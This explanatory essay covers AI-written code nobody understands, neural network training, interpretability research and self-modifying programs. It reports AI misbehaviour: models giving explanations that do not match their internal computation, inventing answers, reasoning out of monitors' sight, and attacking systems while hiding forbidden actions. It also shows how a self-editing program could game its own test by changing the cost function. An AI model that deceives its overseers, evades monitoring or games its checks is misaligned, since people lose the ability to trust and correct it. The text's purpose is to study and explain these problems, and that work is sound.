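These accounts come from people who chose to write about the subject, many of them in response to a blog post by Storey, who also co-wrote the review. They show what the problem looks like to those who have it, but not how many teams have it.

Some teams in the study by Lyu and colleagues hand maintenance back to the AI. When a bug appears in code that nobody understands, a programmer passes the bug to an agent, the agent diagnoses and repairs it, and the team runs its existing tests. Lyu and colleagues also asked 80 practitioners to rate twelve practices, and this practice came last, with 54 per cent calling it effective.

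Having AI fix bugs can make people rely on it more. Each repair adds code that nobody has studied, which makes the next bug harder to trace, so people turn to the AI again. Meanwhile, they get less practice in the skills they need to check its work. Tavantzis and colleagues suspect that such a loop exists but note that nobody has yet investigated it.

The loop does little harm as long as the AI's repairs are right, and it is acceptable in a prototype that the team will soon throw away. But suppose a shop's customers complain that their refunds are a few cents too small. An agent corrects the calculation, the tests pass and the complaints stop, but the shop's tax report uses the same calculation and is now wrong. Someone who knew the system would have thought to check the report, but a team unaware of the connection has no reason to, and may not learn of the error until the tax office reports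 it.

The team is also in trouble if the AI cannot find a repair. This had happened to six of Oertel and colleagues' participants, who kept pasting in error messages and getting new code that failed again, without understanding the problem any better. An outage at the AI provider would leave such a team just as helpless.

Practitioners have proposed ways to break the loop early. Some want at least one person to be able to explain every AI-written change before it goes live. One writer describes an agent that quizzes programmers about new code and blocks the code until they can answer. Others never generate more code than they can review in one sitting. Storey suggests having an agent build a feature again with a different design, now that a second version takes so little work, so that the team can rebuild its understanding. Researchers have not yet tested how well most of these remedies work.

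### The case for not reading everything

Lyu and colleagues interviewed an engineer who compared AI to the compiler. Programmers at first distrusted compilers and wanted to check the machine code, but most eventually stopped looking at it. The engineer expects the same to happen with AI.

Long experience may well justify that kind of trust. But a programming language fixes what each instruction means, so programmers who understand their source code know what the compiled program should do. A request in ordinary English leaves far more undecided. For example, "Add discount codes" does not specify whether the discount is applied before tax, so the AI system has to choose, and the choice is recorded only in code that nobody read.

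The same engineer proposed keeping the specifications and tests and regenerating the program whenever it needs to change. Engineers would then not need to understand the old code, provided the specification contained every decision that mattered. If the specification left something out, the new program might behave differently from the old one.

A more modest defence is that engineers never read everything they relied on, which Storey accepts. Programmers have long used libraries they did not fully understand and copied solutions from websites, and no one person ever had to understand a whole large system. But a popular library usually has maintainers who know it and many users who report its faults. Code that an agent wrote for one team has neither, so if that team does not understand it, probably nobody does.

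AI can also explain code and answer as many questions as a programmer wants to ask. This makes cognitive debt easier to reduce than the payroll company's, especially if the team has kept its prompts. But one of the practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review warns that an AI asked to explain a decision may invent a convincing reason. Storey advises against leaving all the explaining to AI, because a team can then have plenty of documentation without understanding the code. Programmers learn more from an explanation if they test it, for example by using it to predict the cost of a discounted, partly refunded order and then running the program to check.

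## Are neural networks an exception?

A programmer can read the code an AI system wrote, even if the team using it never has. But the AI system's own behaviour depends mainly on its weights, a very long list of numbers that nobody wrote. Booch (2016) described the coming generation of software as "taught instead of programmed" in *It Is Cold. And Lonely*.

Engineers write ordinary code to train and run a neural network. They also choose the network's layout, the training data and the objective, a formula that measures how far the network's output is from the output they want. The training program then sets the weights, billions of them in a large model, through many small corrections.

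### One training step

Suppose engineers are training a tiny spam filter with three weights. For each message, the filter receives two numbers. The first is 1 if the sender is unknown and 0 otherwise, and the second is the number of links. The filter multiplies each number by its own weight, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the third weight to get a score. The score should be 1 for spam and 0 for anything else, and the filter blocks every message that scores above 0.5.

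The weights start at 0.5 for the sender, 0.25 for the links and 0.4 for the sum. The first message comes from an unknown sender and contains two links, so the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, and the score is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. The filter lets the message through, but a person has labelled it as spam, so the score should have been 1. The objective here is the squared error, (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.

The training program now calculates a slope for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight rose slightly. For the third weight the slope is 2 × (0.4 − 1) × 1 = −1.2. For the other two it is 2 × (0.4 − 1) × 0.4, multiplied by the number the weight applies to (1 for the sender, 2 for the links). All three slopes are negative, which means raising any of the weights slightly would reduce the error. The program therefore raises each weight by a tenth of the size of its slope.

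| Weight | Before | Slope | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown sender | 0.5 | −0.48 | 0.548 |
| Links | 0.25 | −0.96 | 0.346 |
| Sum | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.52 |

With the new weights, the same message scores (0.548 + 2 × 0.346) × 0.52, or about 0.64. The filter now blocks it, and the error has fallen to about 0.13.

The engineers chose the inputs, the objective and the step size of 0.1, but none of them decided that the weight for a link should be 0.346. That weight rose twice as much as the sender's because this message had two links, and the next message will change the weights again.

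A language model such as Claude learns in the same way, mostly by predicting the next word in existing texts. Further training then shapes how it answers users. Training normally ends before customers use the model, and its weights stay fixed after that.

### What a trace of a network leaves out

A neural network is explainable in principle, as Booch argued, because every multiplication follows from the weights and the input. With complete training records, engineers could also replay the steps that gave a weight its value. For the toy filter, a trace of the multiplications is a fairly good explanation. For a large model, the trace of a single answer contains billions of multiplications and doesn't show what any of them is for. A weight's history doesn't help much, because it shows which texts raised or lowered the weight, but the weight's current effect depends on all the other weights.

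The payroll program's problem was missing documentation, but no programmer ever had what Naur called a theory of the network, so nobody could have written one down.

The obstacle to understanding neural networks might be immature tools. Henry (2026) argues in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that people who call AI a black box combine two separate claims, that nobody can look inside and that nobody has finished understanding what is there. Customers who reach a model over the internet cannot look inside, but anyone who has the weights can read its internal state layer by layer. Henry compares this with the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had a complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what it does. Henry argues that incomplete understanding is normal in a young science. But the worm also gives reason for caution, since some forty years with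 a full diagram have not been enough to understand a very small nervous system.

Some networks may also have no short explanation. That would be a more serious obstacle than Rice's theorem, which doesn't prevent anyone from explaining one particular network. People can usually summarise a program they wrote, because they had to keep some plan of it in mind while writing. Training, however, keeps whatever reduces the error, whether or not anyone could summarise it. Only research on actual networks can show how much of their behaviour people can usefully summarise.

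### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. The model's individual neurons were hard to interpret because many responded to several seemingly unrelated things.

The researchers therefore trained a replacement model to imitate Claude's internal activity with 30 million "features". These are artificial neurons that often match a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 6, and few of them are active at any one time. For a given prompt, they calculated which features influenced one another and the answer. They discarded features with little influence and grouped similar ones by hand. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.

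The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the activity inside Claude itself. Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph showed features for Texas as an intermediate step. If that was right, swapping them for California's features should produce a different capital. When the researchers did this, Claude answered "Sacramento".

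When Claude added 36 and 59, researchers found two calculations running side by side. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Claude had learned to add and to explain addition from different examples, and nothing in training made the explanation match the calculation.

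The table feature for 6 and 9 also appeared outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the publication year, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A programmer would call this reusing a function, but no programmer wrote the function or decided where to reuse it.

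By the researchers' own judgement, the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stressed that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also did not explain how Claude moves information from word to word, which it took as given. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even behind simple answers.

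### Translating activity into text

A trained person needs an hour or two to read an attribution graph. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for explanations anyone could read. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. The researchers made two copies of the model they were studying. They trained one to describe a set of activations in writing and the other to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. They scored both on how closely the reconstruction matched the original.

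The reconstructions scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is a perfect copy. This score measures how much of the variation in the activations survives translation into words, not how much of the model's behaviour the words explain.

The descriptions have helped engineers find a real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The investigation resembled ordinary debugging, except that the fault was in the data rather than the code.

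The descriptions can also be false. The training does not directly reward truth, and some descriptions mention details that are not in the model's input text. The researchers tested one description by changing a planned rhyme on "rabbit" to one on "mouse" and feeding the difference between the two versions back into the model. The rhyme changed only about half the time.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

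Both methods rely on a second model because researchers had concluded that a network's own neurons were too tangled to study. Nick Cammarata of the AI research company Goodfire, who had helped to establish that view, rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons had one main job, if a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity are counted separately. Only 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

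*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports further experiments on a related model. In each run, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of these activations' effect on predictions therefore seems to come from a small share of strong ones, which are also the easiest to describe. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also found single neurons useful (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

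All these results come from models whose weights are public. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some of the work to carry over to the leading companies' models but notes that outsiders cannot check. A list of what each neuron does also falls far short of explaining how thousands of them together produce an answer. Even a complete description of a program can leave its behavior unknown, as with Antihydra, which fits in a table of six rows but has not been shown either to halt or to run forever.

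Researchers can also find explanations that aren't there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many popular methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. The Sacramento experiment is less open to this criticism than most, because the researchers changed one thing and got the kind of answer they had predicted.

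### Anthropic's change of course

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into meaningful components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

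It has proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools to build monitors for its production models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey also gave reasons that have little to do with how hard the science is. Engineers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to find out what led to each incident.

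Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems whose solution they could measure.

These decisions are weak evidence that a full explanation is impossible, because a team with urgent incidents to investigate has good reason to postpone a long project, even one it expects to succeed. The difficulty of the work is stronger evidence that the obstacle is more than poor access or missing records, since Anthropic's researchers had the weights of their own models and had worked on the problem for years.

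### Does learned behaviour count as designed?

Neural networks can be seen both as ordinary software that nobody has fully explained yet and as the first widely used software whose behaviour nobody designed in detail. These views are compatible, since explaining how a network works would not change how it came about.

Even OS/360, which outgrew any single plan, was designed in the sense that somebody made each change for a reason. A trained network is not designed in this sense, because every correction to a weight is made for the same reason, to reduce the error on some example, and that cannot explain why Claude adds by combining an estimate with a table. Edward Lee's comparison of engineers with breeders fits trained networks better than hand-written programs, because breeders also choose what they want and leave the mechanism to develop.

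Engineers can nevertheless specify a behaviour in outline. Anthropic trains Claude to admit when it doesn't know something, and Claude declined to name the sport of an unknown man, Michael Batkin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found part of the mechanism, in which features for "can't answer" are active by default and features for familiar names suppress them. Anthropic wanted the refusal but did not choose this mechanism, which has an unintended side effect. A familiar name can suppress the refusal even if Claude lacks the fact in question, and Claude then makes up an answer. The researchers found some evidence of this when Claude had to name a paper by an author whose name it recognised.

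*Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in April 2025 called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Amodei also described a practical consequence, which is that a model's makers can discover a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks the model into doing what they forbid) only by trying it or by waiting until someone else does.

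Spam filters and credit-scoring programs used learned weights long before chatbots existed, so the word "first" needs some qualification. But engineers chose one narrow task for each of those programs, and usually the features it could consider. The makers of a language model don't choose most of the tasks it learns. For example, no one at Anthropic set out to build a tool for dating volumes of *Polymer*.

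### What evidence would favour each reading?

The strongest support for the view that the explanation is merely unfinished would come from replacing parts of a network with researchers' explanations of those parts. An engineer who understands the payroll program's rounding can delete the code and write a new version that gives the same results. Tigges and colleagues tried something similar with single neurons. They switched a neuron off, gave another model only a written description of it, and had that model predict how strongly the neuron would have fired at each word. The predictions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The test covered one neuron at a time, and only where it was strongly active. If the same method worked for thousands of neurons at once, and the network still answered new questions as before, it would be hard to maintain that networks are inexplicable.

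This view would also gain support if separate teams reached the same explanation of a behaviour, and if the share explained held steady or rose as models grew. The published figures cannot show such a trend yet, because Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues counted prompts in a private model, while Cammarata counted neurons in a public one.

The lack of design would look like a lasting barrier if explanations stayed almost as long as the network itself even as tools improved. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suspected something similar when they wrote that a faithful description of Claude's mechanisms apparently needs an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Careful teams might also reach different explanations that predict the same behaviour equally well, which Méloux and colleagues regard as a serious theoretical problem for the field. An old wage agreement might show which of two plausible explanations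 of the payroll program is true, but no such document exists for a network. If every possible experiment gave the same result under both explanations, researchers would have no way to choose between them.

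## What would a program need to rewrite its own source code?

A program needs only about twenty lines of Python to rewrite its own source code, but finding changes worth keeping is harder.

### Six requirements

To rewrite its source code and then run the result, a program needs:

- access to its own source code, in a form it can read;
- permission to write to the files that hold the code;
- a way to propose changes, which may be as crude as altering a number or as capable as an AI model that writes whole functions;
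- a way to judge the changes, such as a set of tests, a score or a mathematical proof;
- tools to rebuild and restart itself, since new code usually takes effect only after a restart, and a compiled language also needs a compiler;
- storage that keeps the change, so that the next start uses the new version.

Most software in everyday use lacks nearly all of these. The online shop's engineers write code on their own computers and send a package to the server. If they use a compiled language, the package contains machine code, and the server has neither the source code nor a compiler. The operating system usually runs the shop under an account that can read the program's files but not change them. Many companies also start the program from a fixed master copy, so a change to the running copy disappears at the next restart.

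Phones and games consoles add another barrier by requiring signed releases. The software's maker uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from the program's exact contents. If even one character later changes, the signature no longer matches and the device will not run the program. At many companies, a second engineer also has to review every change before it goes live. These barriers improve security because an intruder who takes over a program can do whatever the program has permission to do, including rewriting it.

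A web browser that updates itself has some of the abilities a program would need to rewrite its own source code. It can replace its own files, restart and keep the new version. But the maker's engineers wrote that version and decided it was good enough, so the browser doesn't propose or judge the changes.

In *Conscientious Software*, Gabriel and Goldman wanted programs that could maintain themselves after delivery. They argued that such programs would have to carry all their source code, their tests and anything else needed for further development. They compared delivered software to a highway, which stays the same until somebody undertakes a major change.

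AI coding agents already come close to rewriting their own source code. Their ordinary work requires them to read and edit files, run tests and start programs. An agent with write permission for the folder that contains its own scaffold can edit the scaffold as it would a customer's code.

### A program that prints its own text

It may seem that a program can't contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, avoids this problem. Here is one in Python:

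```python
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half of the line stores a template under the name `c`. The second half inserts the template into itself and prints the result. Python replaces `%r` with the stored text, including its quotation marks, and turns `%%` into a single `%`. The output is identical to the line, although the program never opens its own file.

The template serves both as the pattern to fill in and as the text that fills it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives a nearly identical quine and compares it to a machine the mathematician John von Neumann devised in the late 1940s. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could build a copy of itself from loose parts. His design had a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them,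 and a controller. The blueprint describes these three parts but not itself. After the constructor builds a new machine from the blueprint, the controller attaches a duplicate of the blueprint so the new machine can repeat the process.

In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved his recursion theorem, which states that for any mechanical rule that turns every program into another program, at least one program behaves exactly like its transformed version. In symbols, if *f* is the rule and φₑ is what program *e* computes, then φₑ = φ_f(e) for some *e*.

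Suppose the rule turns any program into one that prints the original program's text. The theorem then implies that some program, called a quine, prints its own text. More generally, a programmer can include a step that uses the program's own source code and be sure that such a program exists.

Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to self-improvement. Their rule simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified program. The theorem guarantees that there is a program that does all this to its own source code. The number of steps is limited because the rule has to finish for every program, even one that runs forever. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the evaluation is sensible or that the modified program is better.

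Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can form and simulate an adequate description of its own relevant parts. They conclude that nobody has shown that today's language models have such complete access to themselves. The conjecture applies to sustained improvement in their formal model, and a single change requires much less. An ordinary program can open its own file, and an agent can rewrite its scaffold without a description of its weights.

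### A program that edits one of its own numbers

Suppose the online shop sells lamps and wants to know how many should fit in a standard box. A box costs 50 cents plus 10 cents for each lamp it has room for. The following program looks for a cheaper size by editing its own source file:

```python
import math, subprocess, sys
from pathlib import Path

BOX = 10                  # lamps per box
ORDERS = [4, 6, 6, 12]    # lamps in four past orders

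def cost():               # total cost in cents
    boxes = sum(math.ceil(n / BOX) for n in ORDERS)
    return boxes * (50 + 10 * BOX)

if "test" in sys.argv:
    print(cost())
else:
    source = Path(__file__)
    new = source.read_text().replace(f"BOX = {BOX}", f"BOX = {BOX - 1}", 1)
    Path("trial.py").write_text(new)
    trial = subprocess.run([sys.executable, "trial.py", "test"],
                           capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=5)
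    if trial.returncode == 0 and int(trial.stdout) < cost():
        source.write_text(new)
```

The program reads its own text and makes a copy in which the box size is one smaller. It saves the copy as a separate file, runs it in test mode and reads the cost it prints. If the copy finishes within five seconds without an error and its cost is lower, the program overwrites its own file with the new text. Otherwise it leaves the file unchanged.

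With ten lamps to a box, the four orders need five boxes at 150 cents each, or 750 cents. The first five runs go as follows:

| Run | Current size and cost | Trial size and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 lamps, 750 cents | 9 lamps, 700 cents | keep |
| 2 | 9 lamps, 700 cents | 8 lamps, 650 cents | keep |
| 3 | 8 lamps, 650 cents | 7 lamps, 600 cents | keep |
| 4 | 7 lamps, 600 cents | 6 lamps, 550 cents | keep |
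| 5 | 6 lamps, 550 cents | 5 lamps, 800 cents | discard |

Every run after the fifth repeats it. The program meets all six requirements. Python makes two of them easy to meet, because it translates the source code again each time the program starts, and the program is stored in an ordinary text file.

The program finds the best size partly by luck. If it had started at twelve lamps, which cost 680 cents, it would have tried eleven, found that they cost 800 cents, and never changed anything. A programmer could prevent this without making the program more intelligent, by having it try every size from 1 to 20.

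Using two box sizes, for four and six lamps, would lower the cost of the same orders further, to 530 cents. But to find this solution, the program would need to store a second number and write new instructions for choosing between the boxes. Random changes to the text would almost always produce code that doesn't run, so the changes would need to come from a programmer or an AI model that can work out what the code is for.

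If the program got its proposals from an intelligent source, it would also need a better way to test them. The trial copy calculates its own cost, so a proposal that changed the function `cost()` to return zero would pass the test, and the program would adopt it. The shop can prevent this by moving the calculation to a separate program that the first one can't edit. Even then, somebody has to decide whether four past orders are a good guide to future ones, and whether customers would mind getting twelve lamps in two boxes.

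### How deep a change goes

The shallowest changes affect only data and settings, as when the shop records an order or a user picks a colour scheme. Gabriel and Goldman likened such preferences to a building's wall coverings, and plug-ins, which are modules that users add after installation, to its furniture.

Running code can change while the source code stays the same. In just-in-time compilation, the software that runs a program translates heavily used parts of it into faster machine code while the program runs. The new machine code should give the same results as the old and normally disappears when the program stops, so it isn't the lasting change that counts as self-modification.

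Some systems swap whole components while they run. A web server might replace the component that stores recent answers with one better suited to current traffic. It loads the new component, transfers the old one's state and removes the old one. A swap at the wrong moment can leave the server in a state that neither component could have reached alone and that nobody has tested. But people wrote and tested both components, and the server only selects which one to run.

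Programs can also overwrite their own instructions as they run. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues note in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that this has a long history in computer science and that many languages allow it, from assembly language (a readable form of machine code) to Lisp and Python. Self-modification can make a program faster but also less predictable, which makes errors harder to find and creates security risks.

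A program can rewrite itself without getting better at anything. Zhang and colleagues mention the example of polymorphic viruses, which are harmful programs that alter their own code. Each copy looks different, which makes the virus harder for security software to recognise.

Changes to source code last until somebody reverses them, and an engineer can compare the old and new versions line by line. An AI agent's weights can also change if its developers or the agent itself use its experience for further training. Comparing two sets of weights usually shows only that many numbers have changed.

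The deepest changes affect the procedure that makes the changes. In the box program, that procedure includes the line that subtracts one from the box size. The line is in the same file as the box size, so a more capable program could also edit it, for example to try bigger steps.

### A formal description

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, write an agent's make-up at stage *t* as

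*A*ₜ = (*S*ₜ, *H*ₜ, *θ*ₜ)

*S* is the agent's assets, which are its memory, skills, tools and context (the information and instructions it works with). *H* is its architecture, which includes the code that controls the model, the order of steps and any division of labour among agents. *S* and *H* together make up the scaffold. The parameters *θ* are the model's weights.

When the agent works on a task, it produces a piece of software, a record *τ* of what it did, and feedback *f*, such as test results. An update mechanism *U* then uses the record and the feedback to propose a new version of the agent:

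*Ã*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*A*ₜ, *τ*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

The tilde marks a proposed version. If the judge accepts it, it becomes the next version of the agent (*A*ₜ₊₁ = *Ã*ₜ₊₁). Otherwise, the agent stays the same (*A*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ₜ). The box program follows the same rule with a single number.

The notation separates changes to the code an agent works on from changes to the agent itself, which are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent corrects the online shop's refund calculation. This changes the shop but not the agent. If the agent also saves a note that the tax report uses the same calculation, it changes its assets. If it rewrites its scaffold to always run the tax tests before finishing a job, it changes its architecture. If its developers use the record of the repair to train the model further, they change the model's parameters.

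Deeper changes can affect more decisions, but they are also harder to attribute or reverse. Engineers can quickly delete a misleading note. They can also restore an earlier copy of the weights, but they have no simple way to remove one bad lesson from the weights and keep the others. Most researchers have worked on the shallower changes. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 51 mainly change assets, 43 architecture and 14 weights.

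Zhou and colleagues call an agent self-evolving only if the changes improve its later work. To test this, they compare the old and new versions on the same range of tasks with the same budget:

Δ*J* = average of [score of *A*ₜ₊₁ − score of *A*ₜ]

A positive Δ*J* is evidence that the update helped; a change in behavior alone isn't enough. The tasks used to measure Δ*J* should be new to the agent, because an update may help only with the case that prompted it.

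In the formula, *U* is outside the agent and has no *t*, so the update procedure stays the same while everything in *A* changes. The agent may still get better at improving itself, because a better model can make better proposals within a fixed procedure. To let the procedure change too, engineers have to put it in the part the agent can edit.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe "hyperagents", which rewrite their own source code. A hyperagent is a single editable program with one part that works on tasks and another that modifies both parts. In the experiments, people still set the range of tasks, the rule for choosing which earlier version to build on, and the method of evaluation.

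### No perfect judge

An agent that changes itself many times needs an automatic check, or gate, to decide which changes to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can always reach a decision without ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement or rejecting one that is.

Their proof uses the recursion theorem. Suppose a perfect gate exists. Let the current program print 0, and let a replacement count as an improvement only if it prints 1. Somebody can then write a proposal that does the following:

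1. It runs the gate on the current program and the proposal's own source code.
2. If the gate accepts the proposal, it prints 0.
3. If the gate rejects the proposal, it prints 1.

The proposal is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way, just as the perfect checker for the halting problem was. Making the gate's decisions random doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time in every case. Hiding the gate's code makes the proposal harder to find, but it still exists.

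This problem goes away if the gate considers a fixed number of proposals and runs each for a fixed time. It can then test them all and reliably pick one with a higher test score, if there is one. The contrary proposal no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate within its own time limit, and the gate takes longer than that.

But the guarantee covers only the test score. Moser and colleagues show how a program can get worse while its score rises. Suppose a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. The first update makes it solve one task quickly and give up on another. The score rises to 1, but the program now solves only nine tasks. After five such updates, it scores 5 and solves only five tasks. The gate correctly accepted every update because each one raised the score. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from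 time to time with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

These theorems apply only to fully automatic procedures, so they do not cover human review. People might judge better than any automatic gate, but that does not follow from the theorems.

### The Gödel machine

A gate can avoid ever accepting a bad change if it demands a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical machine of this kind, named after Kurt Gödel. It works as follows:

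1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its starting software and what is known about its environment. A utility function defines what counts as success, and it takes into account the cost of computing, including the proof search.
2. While the ordinary program works on the task, the proof searcher tries out pairs consisting of a piece of code, called *switchprog*, and a proof.
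3. It looks for a proof of a particular statement, the target theorem, which is that running *switchprog* now will lead to higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
4. Once it has that proof, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may rewrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

To prove the target theorem, the machine must show that switching now is better than keeping its current software and continuing to search. The proof has to account for even better rewrites that the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms, its utility function and its initial way of searching. The box program, by contrast, takes any step that lowers the cost and can get stuck.

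A Gödel machine's results are only as good as its axioms. To prove that a box for six lamps is better than one for ten, it would need an axiom about future orders. If the axiom were that future orders would follow the pattern of the past four, the proof would be easy. But if customers then started buying lamps in tens, the shop would have the wrong boxes even though the proof was still valid.

The machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Some can't be proved from its axioms, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and others have proofs too long to find in the time available. Moser and colleagues show that any machine that requires such proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove that a new program does better than the old one, the machine may have to prove that the old one never finishes, which can be very hard even for a tiny program such as Antihydra.

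Schmidhuber was not worried by this. He wrote that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt useful changes without proof. The shop's engineers can try a new box on a hundred orders, see that it costs less, and keep it, with a small risk of being wrong.

### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that relies on proofs faces a further difficulty when it considers a successor that will prove things for itself. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. Researchers say such an agent "tiles", like a pattern repeated across a floor. They want to know how the original agent could be sure that its successors would keep its goals.

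Suppose a machine acts only after proving that the action is safe. It considers handing control to a successor that uses the same axioms and rules of proof but works faster. It can't check all the successor's proofs in advance without doing the successor's work itself. It needs a general argument that the successor acts only on what it has proved and that everything it proves is true, so its actions will be safe.

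The machine cannot prove the middle step, that whatever the successor proves is true, because of a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a consistent proof system strong enough for arithmetic, and let *P* be any statement. If *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* can already prove *P*. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

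Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true".
2. Add the assumption that *P* is false to *T* as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that *T* does not prove *P*, because otherwise *P* would be true.
3. If *T* doesn't prove *P*, the assumption that *P* is false leads to no contradiction in *T*. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
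4. By Gödel's result, only an inconsistent system can do that. So the assumption that *P* is false does lead to a contradiction, which means that *T* can prove *P*.

Now let *P* be the statement "deleting all customer records is safe". If the machine could prove that its successor's proofs are always right, it could prove that *P* is true if the successor proves it. By Löb's theorem, the machine could then prove *P* outright. It could prove every other statement the same way, true or false, which would make its reasoning worthless, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

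A machine may be able to approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation would have to reason from weaker axioms than the one before. A machine that rewrites its own code faces the same difficulty. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), such a machine is "not even able to affirm the soundness of its pre-modification reasoning".

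The obstacle arises when a machine tries to approve everything a successor might prove. The machine can still prove a particular fact about a particular program, as engineers did when they proved that the seL4 kernel meets its specification. It could approve a faster sorting routine by proving that the routine sorts correctly, but replacing its own proof searcher could be much harder.

### Proposed answers

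Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions. The report describes such reasoning as one part of keeping a self-improving system in line with human interests.

Some answers keep the demand for proof but limit what the machine may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares showed earlier that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove some convenient facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on this result by showing that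 a network of causes and effects with a particular structure is one such environment.

Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports that several logics of knowledge and belief that are standard in game theory and computer science become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning. It proposes two new logics that avoid this problem while giving a defensible account of what it means to know or believe something.

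A third approach is to give up certainty. An agent might consider its successor's conclusions very probably true and revise that estimate if it finds a mistake. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses this kind of reasoning, in which new arguments can overturn earlier conclusions. The paper suggests that such a reasoner could trust itself, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply.

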